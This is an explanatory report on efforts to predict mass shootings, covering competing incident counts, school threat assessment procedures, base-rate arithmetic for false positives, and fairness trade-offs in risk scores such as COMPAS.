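# Predicting Mass Shootings: Evidence on False Positives and Bias in Threat Assessment and Predictive Policing

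## What is being predicted, and by what methods

Attempts to predict mass shootings aim to identify the attacker before the attack. The evidence can be a threat in a school corridor, an arrest record, a social media post or a conversation with a chatbot. Schools and police forces do this work, and software vendors and AI companies have more recently joined them. Most of it takes place in the United States, which accounts for 73% of mass shootings in developed countries, according to an estimate cited by Peterson, Densley and colleagues in *Epidemiology of Mass Shootings in the United States* (2024). Every method raises the questions of how often it is wrong, whom it is wrong about and who bears the consequences. The answers depend on what the method is meant to predict, and researchers have never agreed on a single definition of "mass shooting".

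### Definitions and counts

Definitions of a mass shooting differ on the number of victims, whether the shooting must happen in public, and whether gang, robbery and family killings count. Peterson and colleagues compared eleven definitions, whose totals range from 137 to 4,681 incidents, partly because the databases cover different spans of years. The largest total comes from the Gun Violence Archive, which counts any event in which four or more people are shot, wherever it happens and for whatever reason, including family killings at home and gang fights. The Violence Project, a database that Peterson and Densley run, requires four or more people killed, at least some of them in public, and excludes shootings that grew out of another crime or a private quarrel. It lists eight mass shootings for 2021. *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026) gives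 the Gun Violence Archive's count for that year as 690.

Counting only shootings in public places excludes most cases. The criminologist Grant Duwe counted 845 shootings between 1976 and 2018 in which four or more people died, and only 158 of them happened in public, according to Obbie's *Mass Shootings* (2021), a research review for the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation. Mass shootings overall had declined from a peak about twenty years earlier, but public ones had become more frequent over the last decade.

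Several organisations have published counts for 2025. The FBI tracks "active shooter" incidents, in which someone tries to kill people in a populated area, regardless of the number of casualties. WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026) summarises the latest figures. The Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University keep a database of mass killings by any weapon, which Axios used for *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025). *Mass killings fall to lowest level in nearly two decades* (Dorgan, 2025) gives the share of those killings that involved guns. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) includes only attacks on victims chosen at random or for what they symbolise, so its count is the closest to what most people picture.

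| Count | Victims required | Place and exclusions | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive (Boschma and colleagues) | Four or more shot | Anywhere; no exclusions | 407 |
| FBI active shooter incidents (WaterISAC) | No minimum | Populated area | 34 |
| Mass public shootings (Schildkraut and colleagues) | More than one killed or injured | Public or populated place; no gang violence, militancy or terrorism | 20 |
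| Mass killings (Axios; Dorgan) | Four or more killed, by any weapon | Anywhere; no exclusions | 17 by early December, 14 of them with guns |

Whether the count rose or fell depends on the row. The criminologist James Alan Fox, who manages that database, wrote in Northeastern University's *There's no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real* that the year ended with fewer mass killings than any since at least 2006. The FBI's figure rose 42% from 24 incidents in 2024 but stayed below the five-year average of 43. The 20 mass public shootings killed 36 people and injured 97. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018, last updated 21 October 2026) lists 518 such attacks since 1966, which killed 1,745 people.

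Counts of school attacks differ, even under the same definition. Schildkraut and colleagues place four of their 20 attacks at schools or colleges, with six people killed and 43 injured. The FBI also lists four, two at high schools and two on college campuses. David Riedman, who created the K-12 School Shooting Database, applied the FBI's definition in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* and found eight at primary and secondary schools alone. The most serious disagreement concerns Annunciation Catholic School in Minneapolis, where on 27 August 2025 a gunman fired on pupils at a morning prayer service, killing two children and wounding 27 other people. The FBI did not file the attack under education, as anyone can check. Riedman suspects a political motive for the omission, but that is his opinion.

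The Minneapolis attack also falls outside every definition that requires four deaths. A researcher who tested a warning system against one of the four-death databases would therefore have to count an accurate warning about this gunman as a false positive.

Wider definitions give larger school totals. *School shootings in the US* (Matthews, O'Kruk and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 31 shootings by 10 July 2026, 21 on the grounds of primary and secondary schools and ten on college campuses. The K-12 School Shooting Database uses a wider definition that includes any case in which someone brandishes a gun with intent to harm or a bullet hits school property. Fatal shootings are much rarer. *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works* (Cornell, 2025) reports that 22 of the country's roughly 130,000 schools had one in 2024. On 15 October 2026 a gun attack at Silver Rail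 Elementary School in Bend, Oregon, killed children aged 5, 8 and 11. One of them was the youngest person to die in a school shooting since Education Week began its tally eight years earlier, according to *A Shooting Strikes an Elementary School. Some Doubt Policy Change Will Follow* (Schwartz, 2026).

### Four ways of looking for danger

In profiling, an analyst assembles the traits that past attackers seem to share, then looks for other people who have them. In 1999, the year of the Columbine High School attack, the FBI brought experts together to debate profiling school shooters, and the report that followed argued against any such profile. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie set out the reasons in Education Next's *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible*. The popular stereotype is a white male loner who is angry, perhaps suicidal and deep in some subculture. A great many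 harmless students fit that description, which would be a problem even if every attacker fit it too. The stereotype also misses some attackers. In a study of 785 shootings on school property between 1970 and 2020, 37% of the shooters were adults, and in the 276 cases with race on record only 44% were white. The mismatch is partly due to the study's definition, which includes gang violence and personal feuds as well as massacres.

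Threat assessment starts with someone who has already made a threat or caused concern. A team investigates, judges how serious the matter is and tries to manage the risk. The US Secret Service developed the approach to protect presidents and other public figures, then turned to schools. In 81% of the school attacks examined in its 2002 study, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning the attack. Researchers call it leakage when an attacker communicates such an intent beforehand. If other people usually know something beforehand, a school can act on warnings instead of ranking all its students by risk. According to Cornell, 85% of US schools now report having a threat assessment team. Florida made teams compulsory after the 2018 killings at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland.

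Automated scanning uses software for the first review of emails, documents, posts or chats. The program flags passages that resemble threats, either by matching a list of words or by using a classifier, a statistical model trained on labelled examples. In schools, the practice grew out of the web filters that many districts installed in the early 2000s. Some criminologists have pressed for more of it. Obbie recounts that the editors of a 2020 journal issue on mass violence wanted the government to fund a crash programme to develop technology for monitoring social media. Like threat assessment, scanning looks for words rather than traits. But because it reads everybody's messages, nearly all the people it screens are harmless, which is the same problem that made profiling fail.

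Police forecasting comes in two forms. Place-based prediction estimates where and when crime will occur, so that commanders can direct patrols. It grew out of the hot-spot maps that analysts drew from past crime reports. Person-based prediction scores or lists named people by their estimated risk of committing or suffering violence. It developed from the statistical scores that parole boards began using in the 1920s. A wrong forecast about a place affects everyone who lives in the neighbourhood where officers are sent, while a wrong score affects the person scored.

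Neither form was designed to predict mass shootings. Burglaries and street shootings are common enough for forecasters to learn from them and for critics to check the forecasts, so there is much more evidence on police tools than on predicting mass shootings. The economist Sara Heller and colleagues trained a model on Chicago police data to identify likely shooting victims. Ritchie, in Education Next, writes that someone might one day build a similar model for mass shooters, but he thinks it may never work.

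Cameras with software that detects guns already in view do not predict anyone's conduct, so they belong to none of these groups.

### The CSTAG procedure

The Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG) show what a threat assessment team does. A University of Virginia group led by the psychologist Dewey Cornell began developing the guidelines in 2001. Cornell discloses a financial interest in CSTAG training. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, 2024) describes a team of school administrators, law enforcement, mental health staff and others whom the school selects. Cornell teaches the guidelines' five steps through an invented student, Ben. Two classmates tell a teacher they heard Ben say he was going to kill a boy named Caleb.

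The team first finds out what happened by interviewing Ben, Caleb and the witnesses, and writes down the exact words. It asks Ben what he meant, why he said it, how he thinks Caleb feels about it and what he is going to do now. If nothing Ben said or did suggests an intent to harm, there is no threat. In one version of the story, the boys were discussing the video game Fortnite, Caleb confirms this, and the team takes no further action.

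In another version, Ben did say it. He was furious because Caleb had been taunting him about a basketball game. He explains that he wants to beat Caleb when they play again next week. He is sorry, and the witnesses support his account. At the second step, the team asks whether the statement expressed humour, rhetoric, anger or frustration that it can resolve so that no intent to harm remains. The team can resolve Ben's anger, so it treats the statement as a transient threat and closes the case, adding counselling or other help if he needs it.

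A threat that the team cannot resolve in this way is substantive, meaning it carries a continuing intent to harm. In the third step, the team responds to every substantive threat by protecting the possible victims, warning the intended victim and the parents, looking for a way to settle the conflict, and disciplining the student where appropriate. The team also grades the threat as serious or very serious. A threat to hit or fight someone is serious, and the case can end at this step. A threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon is very serious.

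Suppose Ben denies having said anything about Caleb, but the police officer assigned to the school tells the team that the two boys belong to rival gangs and passes on a rumour that Ben has a gun. The team would treat this as a very serious substantive threat and go to the fourth step, a safety evaluation. It interviews Ben again, along with his parents, Caleb, school staff and any outside professionals who know him. It screens him for mental health needs while police investigate, and the school may suspend him or place him elsewhere for a short time. The team then writes a safety plan to reduce the danger and meet Ben's needs. In the fifth step, it carries out the plan, stays in contact with him and revises the plan as needed.

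The teacher received the same report each time, but an apology and witnesses who agreed led to one outcome, and a police officer's information, part of it rumour, led to the other. Considering this context is the method's strength compared with a keyword filter, which would have flagged every version, but it can also introduce bias. If the gang label is wrong, so is much of the case against Ben, and a student about whom police hold more information, accurate or not, is more exposed to that mistake.

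### Why error still matters

Cornell and other proponents say that threat assessment manages risk and does not predict violence. In a passage quoted by Education Next, Cornell describes the obstacles to rigorous research on predicting mass violence as insurmountable. Proponents argue that a team does not need to know who would have attacked, because settling a feud between two boys lowers the chance of violence whichever boy was more dangerous. Obbie reports Cornell's argument that such help can prevent harm even when prediction is impossible. Waiting for a threat also avoids some of the problems caused by a low base rate, the share of a population that will do the thing predicted.

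The argument is persuasive for counselling and mediation, because a student who receives them unnecessarily loses little. It is weaker for the rest of the procedure. Calling a threat transient means judging that the student will not act on it, and calling it very serious brings in the police. Both are judgements about future conduct, whatever they are called, and both can be wrong. Cornell himself describes threat assessment as a way to avoid both overreaction, which punishes a student whose threat was not serious, and underreaction, which fails to stop a student whose threat was serious.

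A false positive is a person, place or message flagged as dangerous where no attack or crime would have followed. A false negative is one that nobody flagged, or that someone judged harmless, before an attack or crime. Some false negatives arise before a threat assessment team meets, because the attacker made no threat or the people who heard a threat did not report it.

False positives and false negatives can be counted only against a stated outcome. A team that rates a threat of a fistfight as serious has not forecast a shooting, so it would be unfair to count the case as a false alarm about one. False positives are also hard to confirm, because they depend on what would have followed without intervention. When a team intervenes and no attack comes, it may have prevented a killing or misjudged a harmless student, and usually nobody can tell which. A missed attacker becomes national news,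 so schools and police learn about their false negatives far more reliably than about their false positives. They also have good reason to fear false negatives more.

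## The arithmetic of predicting rare attacks

Schools rarely learn about their false positives, but anyone who knows a method's accuracy and the base rate can estimate how many it will produce. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 50 million school students, 10 of them will carry out an attack in the coming year, and the authorities screen every student with a single test.

The test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90%, so it catches 9 of the 10 attackers. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99%. It wrongly flags the other 1% of harmless students, about 500,000 people.

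| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 500,000 | 500,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 49,499,990 | 49,499,991 |
| Total | 10 | 49,999,990 | 50,000,000 |

A head teacher with a flagged student needs a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In the top row of the table, it is 9 out of 500,009, or about 0.002%, so roughly one flagged student in 55,600 is an attacker. Education Next gives a smaller example, in which a 99% accurate test screens 100,000 people, including one future shooter, and wrongly flags 1,000. The base rate there is fifty times higher, but 99.9% of the flags are still wrong.

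Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the predictive value for any population. The chance that a flagged student is an attacker equals the chance that a student is an attacker whom the test flags, divided by the chance that the test flags a student at all:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

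The base rate is 10 in 50 million, or 0.0000002. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.0000002, or 0.00000018. The bottom is almost exactly 0.01, because nearly all of it comes from the harmless students. Dividing gives 0.000018, or 0.0018%.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a test that caught all 10 attackers would still flag half a million other students. For half the flags to be right, a test that caught 9 of the 10 attackers could wrongly flag only 9 of the 49,999,990 harmless students. That requires a specificity of 99.999982%, or one wrong flag for every 5.6 million harmless students.

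It would also be very hard to show that a test was that good. It would have to clear about 17 million harmless students without one false flag before we could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was that low. Its sensitivity would be uncertain because there are so few attackers. Catching 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. In *Lessons Learned on the Methodological Challenges in Studying Rare Violent Incidents*, written for the research arm of the US Justice Department, Lopez, Crimmins and colleagues (2024) write that public mass shootings are so rare that researchers lack the data to develop and test models of them.

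The same thing happens with real tools and less extreme outcomes. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, a study of 13,806 patients discharged from hospital, tested a screening tool based on sex, age, previous convictions, and alcohol and drug abuse. About 1% of the patients it flagged were convicted of a violent offence within a year, compared with six of the 2,359 it did not flag. More than 99% of the unflagged patients therefore avoided a conviction, but so did about 99% of the flagged patients. The tool's predictive value rose markedly when the researchers recalculated it for base rates of up to 10%.

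### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists have known about this problem for seventy years. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rate would by itself. The screening test above fails badly by that standard. Someone who declared all 50 million students harmless would make 10 mistakes, while the test makes about 500,000. (The comparison treats every mistake as equally bad, which nobody would accept when one kind is a massacre.)

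Meehl and Rosen also noticed a habit among their colleagues, which *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes as equating a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. People can easily make the same mistake after a shooting. If 90% of past attackers had shown some sign, a student who shows it would not necessarily be 90% likely to attack, or even 1% likely.

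Edward Mulvey and Elizabeth Cauffman applied the argument to schools in a 2001 *American Psychologist* article, *The Inherent Limits of Predicting School Violence*. The same year, Reddy, Borum and colleagues, most of whom worked for the US Secret Service, concluded in *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* that planned school attacks were too rare for any statistical formula to ever be sensitive or specific enough to pick out the attackers with reasonable accuracy. Strictly, a low base rate lowers a given test's predictive value, not its sensitivity or specificity. It also leaves researchers with too few cases from which to build a better test.

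### What a second test adds

The obvious remedy is to test the flagged students again. Odds make the effect easier to follow than probabilities do. Before any test, the odds that a student is an attacker are 10 to 49,999,990, or about 1 to 5 million. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the rate at which the test flags attackers divided by the rate at which it flags harmless students, here 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

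odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The result is 90 to 5 million, or about 1 to 55,600, as before. A second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 90 again, giving about 1 to 617. It cuts the 500,000 false positives to 5,000 and still flags about 8 of the 9 attackers. A third test would leave about 7 attackers and 50 harmless students flagged. Most of the remaining flags would be right only after a fourth test, and by then the tests would have missed about a third of the attackers.

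This works only if each test's errors are independent of the others', and errors in tests of the same person seldom are. If two programs both react to violent language, a student who writes horror stories will set off both. Suppose the second program flags half of the harmless students whom the first one flagged, instead of 1%. Its likelihood ratio within that group falls from 90 to 1.8, and 250,000 harmless students remain on the list. If it flagged exactly the same people as the first, it would add no information. A checklist, a classifier and a worried teacher may look like three separate pieces of evidence when all three are responding to the same essay.

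Reddy and colleagues rightly argue that no school could ignore a student who had recently acquired a weapon and told friends to stay away from the library at nine on Friday morning. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, although they object to starting from the base rate because they think it is so low that a student with every known risk factor would still come out as unlikely to attack. Suppose that in one year 1 of the 10 attackers behaves like the student in their example and so do 10 harmless students. The behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of about 500,000, and the odds that this student is an attacker are 1 to 10.

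Rarity alone does not make attackers impossible to find. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* uses the example of a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find only if it looks like the hay. Anger, isolation and an interest in weapons are weak evidence because many harmless students share them, but hardly any harmless students have a specific plan with a date, so such a plan is strong evidence.

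To calculate a likelihood ratio, researchers need to know how often harmless people show the sign, which they cannot learn from studies of attackers. For terrorism, *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 members of the general public about risk indicators and compared their answers with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists. It also tried indirect questions, but these produced implausibly low figures, and direct questions worked better.

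### Starting from a threat

Proponents of threat assessment reply that their teams never screen 50 million students, and Education Next accepts that starting from a threat avoids the needle-in-a-haystack problem. How much this helps depends on what the team is trying to predict.

Suppose that 8 of the 10 attackers make a threat that reaches a school team, and that 500,000 students who will not attack do so too. The threat then serves as a first test with a likelihood ratio of 80, raising the base rate from 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 62,500. If the team judges these students with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which is generous, it will rate about 7 attackers and 5,000 other students as dangerous. About one in 700 of the students it rates as dangerous would have carried out an attack. That is much better than one in 55,600 without the first test, but the team is still wrong about nearly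 all the students it rates as dangerous.

The same calculation gives a very different result for ordinary violence. If one in ten students who make threats would otherwise hit someone, a team with the same accuracy would be right about 91% of those it flagged. That rate is realistic because fights are common. Reddy and colleagues cite figures from the 1990s that put a student's chance of getting into a fight at school in a year at about 1 in 8. The chance of dying at school, by homicide or suicide, was no greater than 1 in a million. The reply therefore holds for fights and assaults but mostly fails for shootings, unless the threat comes with evidence as specific as the warning about the library. Follow-up studies of referred students provide observed rates that can replace these invented ones.

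Success in predicting fights does not carry over to predicting shootings, either. In a 2022 review of 761 studies of school violence, described in Education Next, Jillian Turanovic and colleagues found that past antisocial behaviour was the best predictor of violence in general, though the correlation was only moderate. The correlation was far weaker for bringing a weapon to school.

Teams also need predictions over shorter periods than most researchers do. They want to know whether a student is dangerous this week, and the base rate for a week is much lower than for a year. *Suicide risk assessment* models this effect for recently discharged psychiatric patients. In its model, there are about 77 false positives for every correct prediction over one year, and 4,600 or more over a single day. Some of these errors are only about timing, since a patient who dies by suicide three months later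 counts as a false positive for the first week. A school that monitors a student less closely after a quiet week could make the opposite mistake if the student is still planning an attack.

The advantage of starting from threats might also shrink. Education Next raises the possibility that future attackers will keep quiet once they learn that schools take threats seriously. Students who were only joking or angry would have less reason to change, so sensitivity would fall while most of the false positives remained.

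### What each error costs

Whether a school should act on a flag with a low predictive value also depends on how much harm comes from missing an attacker compared with flagging a harmless person. Most methods produce a score or a grade, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold flags more attackers but also more harmless people.

If acting on a flag would certainly prevent the attack, acting is justified when the harm of a missed attack, divided by the harm of a false positive, exceeds the number of false positives for each true one. For the test of all 50 million students, a missed attack would have to be more than 55,600 times as bad as a false positive. For the threat assessment team, the threshold is about 700. If the response would prevent only one attack in ten, both thresholds are ten times higher.

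Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates from criminal justice that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. At a ratio of 15, acting on flags is worthwhile only if at least one in 16 is right. Those estimates concern ordinary reoffending, and a massacre is far worse, so a much higher ratio is defensible if the response is mild. Expelling 500,000 flagged students would still be indefensible, and even giving each of them an hour with a counsellor would keep 250 people busy full-time for a year to reach nine attackers, whom an hour's conversation might not help.

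The right threshold therefore depends on the action that follows. A school can reasonably talk to a student on slight evidence, but it should need far stronger evidence before it suspends the student or calls the police. In psychiatry, *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* warns that low predictive value leads to excessive restrictions on patients who would never have hurt anyone.

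Comparing the total harm from misses and false positives also leaves out who suffers it. Misses harm the victims of attacks, while false positives harm people who pose no threat and who may come disproportionately from one group.

### When groups have different base rates

The best-known dispute about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both cannot also have equal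 false positive and false negative rates across them.

The explanation is an identity that links the false positive rate (the share of harmless people flagged, or 1 − specificity) to the base rate, the predictive value and the miss rate (1 − sensitivity):

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × (1 − miss rate)

The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people who are flagged, can be calculated from the base rate, the miss rate and the predictive value. Multiplying the base rate by (1 − miss rate) gives the true cases flagged, as a share of the whole group. Multiplying that by (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value gives the false positives as a share of the whole group. Dividing by (1 − base rate) converts this to a share of the harmless people.

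Two hypothetical groups, each of 1,000 people, have base rates of 10% and 20%. In both, the predictive value is 50% and the miss rate is 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 100 | 200 |
| Offenders flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Harmless people flagged | 60 | 120 |
| All harmless people | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

Flagged students are equally likely to be offenders in both groups, and the method misses the same share of offenders in each. Yet a harmless student in Group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in Group A. If every flag led to a ten-day suspension, harmless students would lose an average of 1.5 days in Group B and 0.67 in Group A. If every flag led to useful help instead, Group B would receive more of it.

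Chouldechova lists the ways to equalize the false positive rates, each of which gives up some other kind of equality. To bring Group B's rate down to 6.7% at the same predictive value, the method would have to miss 73% of that group's offenders. If it instead kept both error rates equal across the groups, the predictive value would rise to 69% in Group B, and a flag in Group A would be weaker evidence than one in Group B. Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may be the best choice in some cases. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward County data to study pretrial release decisions and found that the trade-off between public safety and such fairness requirements can be large.

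Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate. The first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the people given a 30% risk offend, in each group separately. The second is that future offenders receive the same average score, x, in both groups. The third is that people who will not offend also receive the same average score, y, in both groups. Because a calibrated score averages out to the group's base rate p, p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. If p differs between the groups, both can satisfy this equation only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction.

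The theorem applies to people as much as to software. A threat assessment team whose ratings were equally reliable for two groups with different base rates would face the same conflict. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, by Berk, Heidari and colleagues, distinguishes at least six definitions of fairness.

The result shows that some gap must exist when base rates differ, but a biased tool could make the gap larger than necessary. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times higher for black defendants than for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge reduced that figure to 1.7, so those differences explained only part of the gap.

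Because attacks are so rare, all but nine of the 500,009 students the screening test flags are harmless. The group it flags most often is therefore also the one it wrongly flags most often. Nine true cases are far too few to show whether a flag is equally reliable for different groups. Researchers can measure differences in who gets flagged, but they can seldom establish whether those differences reflect differences in risk.

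### Base rates drawn from arrest records

The calculations so far assume that each group's base rate is known. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rate over two years was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, but the records include only offences that came to official attention. Chouldechova points out that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to the FBI, so many offenders never appear in such data.

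Unequal enforcement can make two groups' base rates look different when they are the same. Suppose that 20% of people in both Group A and Group B offend, but the police catch every offender in Group B and only half of those in Group A. The records would show a base rate of 10% for Group A and 20% for Group B, as in the table. A researcher might conclude that Group B's higher false positive rate was an unavoidable result of its higher risk, when the cause was the policing. The researcher would also count 100 uncaught offenders in Group A as harmless, so some of that group's apparent false positives would be correct predictions. If the police then used the scores to decide whom to watch, the gap in the records could widen in a feedback loop.

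Mass shootings seldom go unrecorded, but this kind of bias arises when researchers have too few attacks to study and use arrests, suspensions or referrals instead.

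## Studies of past attackers and foiled plots

In most research on warning signs, researchers collect records on past attackers and count how many showed each sign. This design, called a case series, can estimate sensitivity but not specificity or predictive value, because it leaves out people who showed the same signs but did not attack.

### The main case series

The Secret Service's 2002 study covered 37 school attacks. Its researchers used interviews and police, school, court and mental health records, but according to Lopez and colleagues, they had limited access to official records and often relied on public information instead.

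The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 that each injured or killed at least three people. Three-quarters of the attackers had behaved or communicated in ways that worried someone. Half were retaliating over a grievance, over half had symptoms of mental illness, and a quarter held hateful or conspiratorial beliefs. A fifth had a worrying interest in violence, compared with half of the attackers in the agency's 2019 study of school attacks. Nearly all had faced a serious personal difficulty in the previous five years, such as money trouble or a family problem, but so have many other people. The Secret Service warns that most people who show these behaviours will never carry out an attack, and that no profile of an attacker exists.

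The FBI's 2018 study of pre-attack behaviour covered active shooters from 2000 to 2013, so it too began with people who had attacked. RAND's *For Further Reading*, a reading list on warning signs, also includes later papers comparing active shooters with other people of concern.

A study by the research organisation CNA, *Trends and Recommendations Homicides in K 12 Schools* (2026), found that 26 of 35 perpetrators of school killings had at least one documented warning sign. The most common signs were increased aggression, in 13 cases, and a fascination with weapons, in 11. A school that looked only for increased aggression would have missed 22 of the 35. CNA's companion study, *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026), treats suicidal thinking and acute crisis as more useful for prevention than a psychiatric diagnosis. More than a third of the shooters in that study killed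 themselves during the attack.

### The same signs in the general population

The Violence Project is unusual in comparing some of its figures with those for the general population. A 2024 review by Peterson and colleagues covers the 194 perpetrators in the project's database, who carried out 190 mass shootings between 1966 and May 2023. Dividing the percentage of perpetrators who showed a sign by the percentage of the general population who show it gives roughly that sign's likelihood ratio, because attackers are such a tiny share of the population.

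| Sign | Mass shooters | US population | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a psychotic disorder | 24.7% | 1% | 25 |
| Military service | 26% | 7% | 3.7 |
| Evidence of an autism spectrum disorder | 6.2% | 1.8% | 3.4 |
| Evidence of a mood disorder | 24.2% | 9.7% in a given year | 2.5 |
| Has taken psychiatric medication | 22.7% | Similar | 1 |

A ratio of 25 is far too low to identify individual attackers. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so about 2.6 million would have a psychotic disorder. In a year with eight mass shooters, about two would belong to that group, or one in every 1.3 million people with such a disorder. A rule that flagged people with psychotic disorders would therefore flag almost entirely harmless people. A rule based on military service would likewise flag almost entirely harmless veterans.

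The true ratio is probably lower, because researchers measured the two groups differently. Coders searched the shooters' whole lives for any evidence of a disorder, while population rates come from ordinary surveys and records. Adam Lankford and Rebecca Cowan rechecked the database's mental health coding and found some sign of mental illness even in the shooters who had seemed healthier. The disorder was also often irrelevant to the crime. Peterson and colleagues cite a study in which psychotic symptoms played no part in about 70% of mass shootings and a major part in about 10%.

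These figures cover diagnoses and life history. The case series provide no comparable rates for the behaviour that worries teachers and relatives, such as anger, withdrawal or holding a grudge.

### How many attackers leak

Leakage, or announcing an intent to hurt someone, should be a stronger sign than anger because fewer harmless people do it. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found leakage in 79 (46.5%) of 170 perpetrators in the Violence Project database. Of those 79, 35 had threatened a shooting and 44 had threatened violence in more general terms. A method that flagged only explicit threats of a shooting would therefore have identified at most 21% of the 170.

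Young attackers leaked more often. Of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools, 12 leaked, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 64% to nearly 100%. Of the 79 attackers who leaked, most did so in person and only ten did so online. The database goes back to 1966, which lowers the online figure, but even in the Secret Service's more recent series, just over three-quarters of attackers had no known worrying communications online.

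Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, report that 85.7% of perpetrators leaked, but the way they selected cases was bound to give a high figure. They identified 370 mass public shootings from 1999 to 2024 and analysed only 171. *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators*, which uses the same 171 cases, explains that the researchers kept only shootings with confirmed leakage or other warning behaviour. The 150 perpetrators who leaked are about 40% of all 378 perpetrators in the original list, which is close to the Violence Project's rate.

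The 2021 paper also lists earlier estimates, most of them from small samples.

| Attackers studied | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 deadliest US mass shootings, 1998–2018 | Violent thoughts or intent | 87% |
| 37 school attacks (Secret Service) | At least one other person knew | 81% |
| 30 adult mass murderers | Some form of leakage | 67% |
| 115 public mass shooters, 1990–2014 | Leakage | 58% |
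| 34 adolescent mass murderers | Threatening statements | 58% |
| 170 mass public shooters, 1966–2019 (Peterson and colleagues) | Intent to do harm | 46.5% |
| The same 170 | Threat of a shooting | 21% |
| 175 mass public shooters, 1999–2024, chosen for their warning signs (Schildkraut and colleagues) | Violent thoughts or intent | 85.7% |

The highest figures come from notorious attacks, schools, and a sample of cases chosen because they showed warning signs. For mass public shooters in general, around half is a more credible figure.

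Because so much leakage is vague, Peterson and her co-authors argue that threat assessment may be too narrow when it focuses on specific threats or on sorting transient threats from substantive ones. The Secret Service likewise advises communities not to wait for a threat that names the target, place and time. This would catch more attackers but also flag many more harmless people, and a case series cannot show how many. As a rough indication, *Averting Tragedy* (Rocque, Gerdes and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 151 school threats in September 2021 alone, while the Violence Project found 12 school mass shooters over 54 years who had leaked.

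The 2021 paper describes leakage as a cry for help, since attackers who had been suicidal or had received counselling were more likely to leak. Of the 49 who had been in counselling, 36 had leaked. The paper therefore recommends crisis support over expulsion or criminal charges, on the grounds that punishment could discourage people from speaking. Counsellors also take notes on what people tell them, so part of the association may reflect better records. The recommendation is sensible either way, because offering support to someone who does not need it does little harm.

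### How hindsight adds warning signs

These studies count a warning sign even if nobody could have acted on it. In October 2018, Robert Bowers killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* applies an 18-item checklist to the case and marks leakage as present, but the only leakage it identifies is a post Bowers made about one minute before the attack.

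Investigators also search attackers' lives far more thoroughly than anyone searches the life of a harmless person. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi filed more than 280 requests for public records and collected about 154,600 pages, or about 900 per shooting. They looked for 25 kinds of concerning behaviour, including fights, poor school performance and changes in sleep, and found an average of 6.6 per perpetrator. We do not know how many they would find in 900 pages about an unhappy teenager who never attacked anyone.

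These studies arrange their findings along the "path to intended violence", a model that runs from a grievance through violent ideas, planning and preparation to the attack. People on the path may skip stages, go backwards or be at several stages at once. This may describe accurately how attackers behave, but a model this flexible can fit almost any attacker's history after the attack. It also makes it hard to tell harmless people from future attackers, since many harmless people have a grievance and some have violent thoughts.

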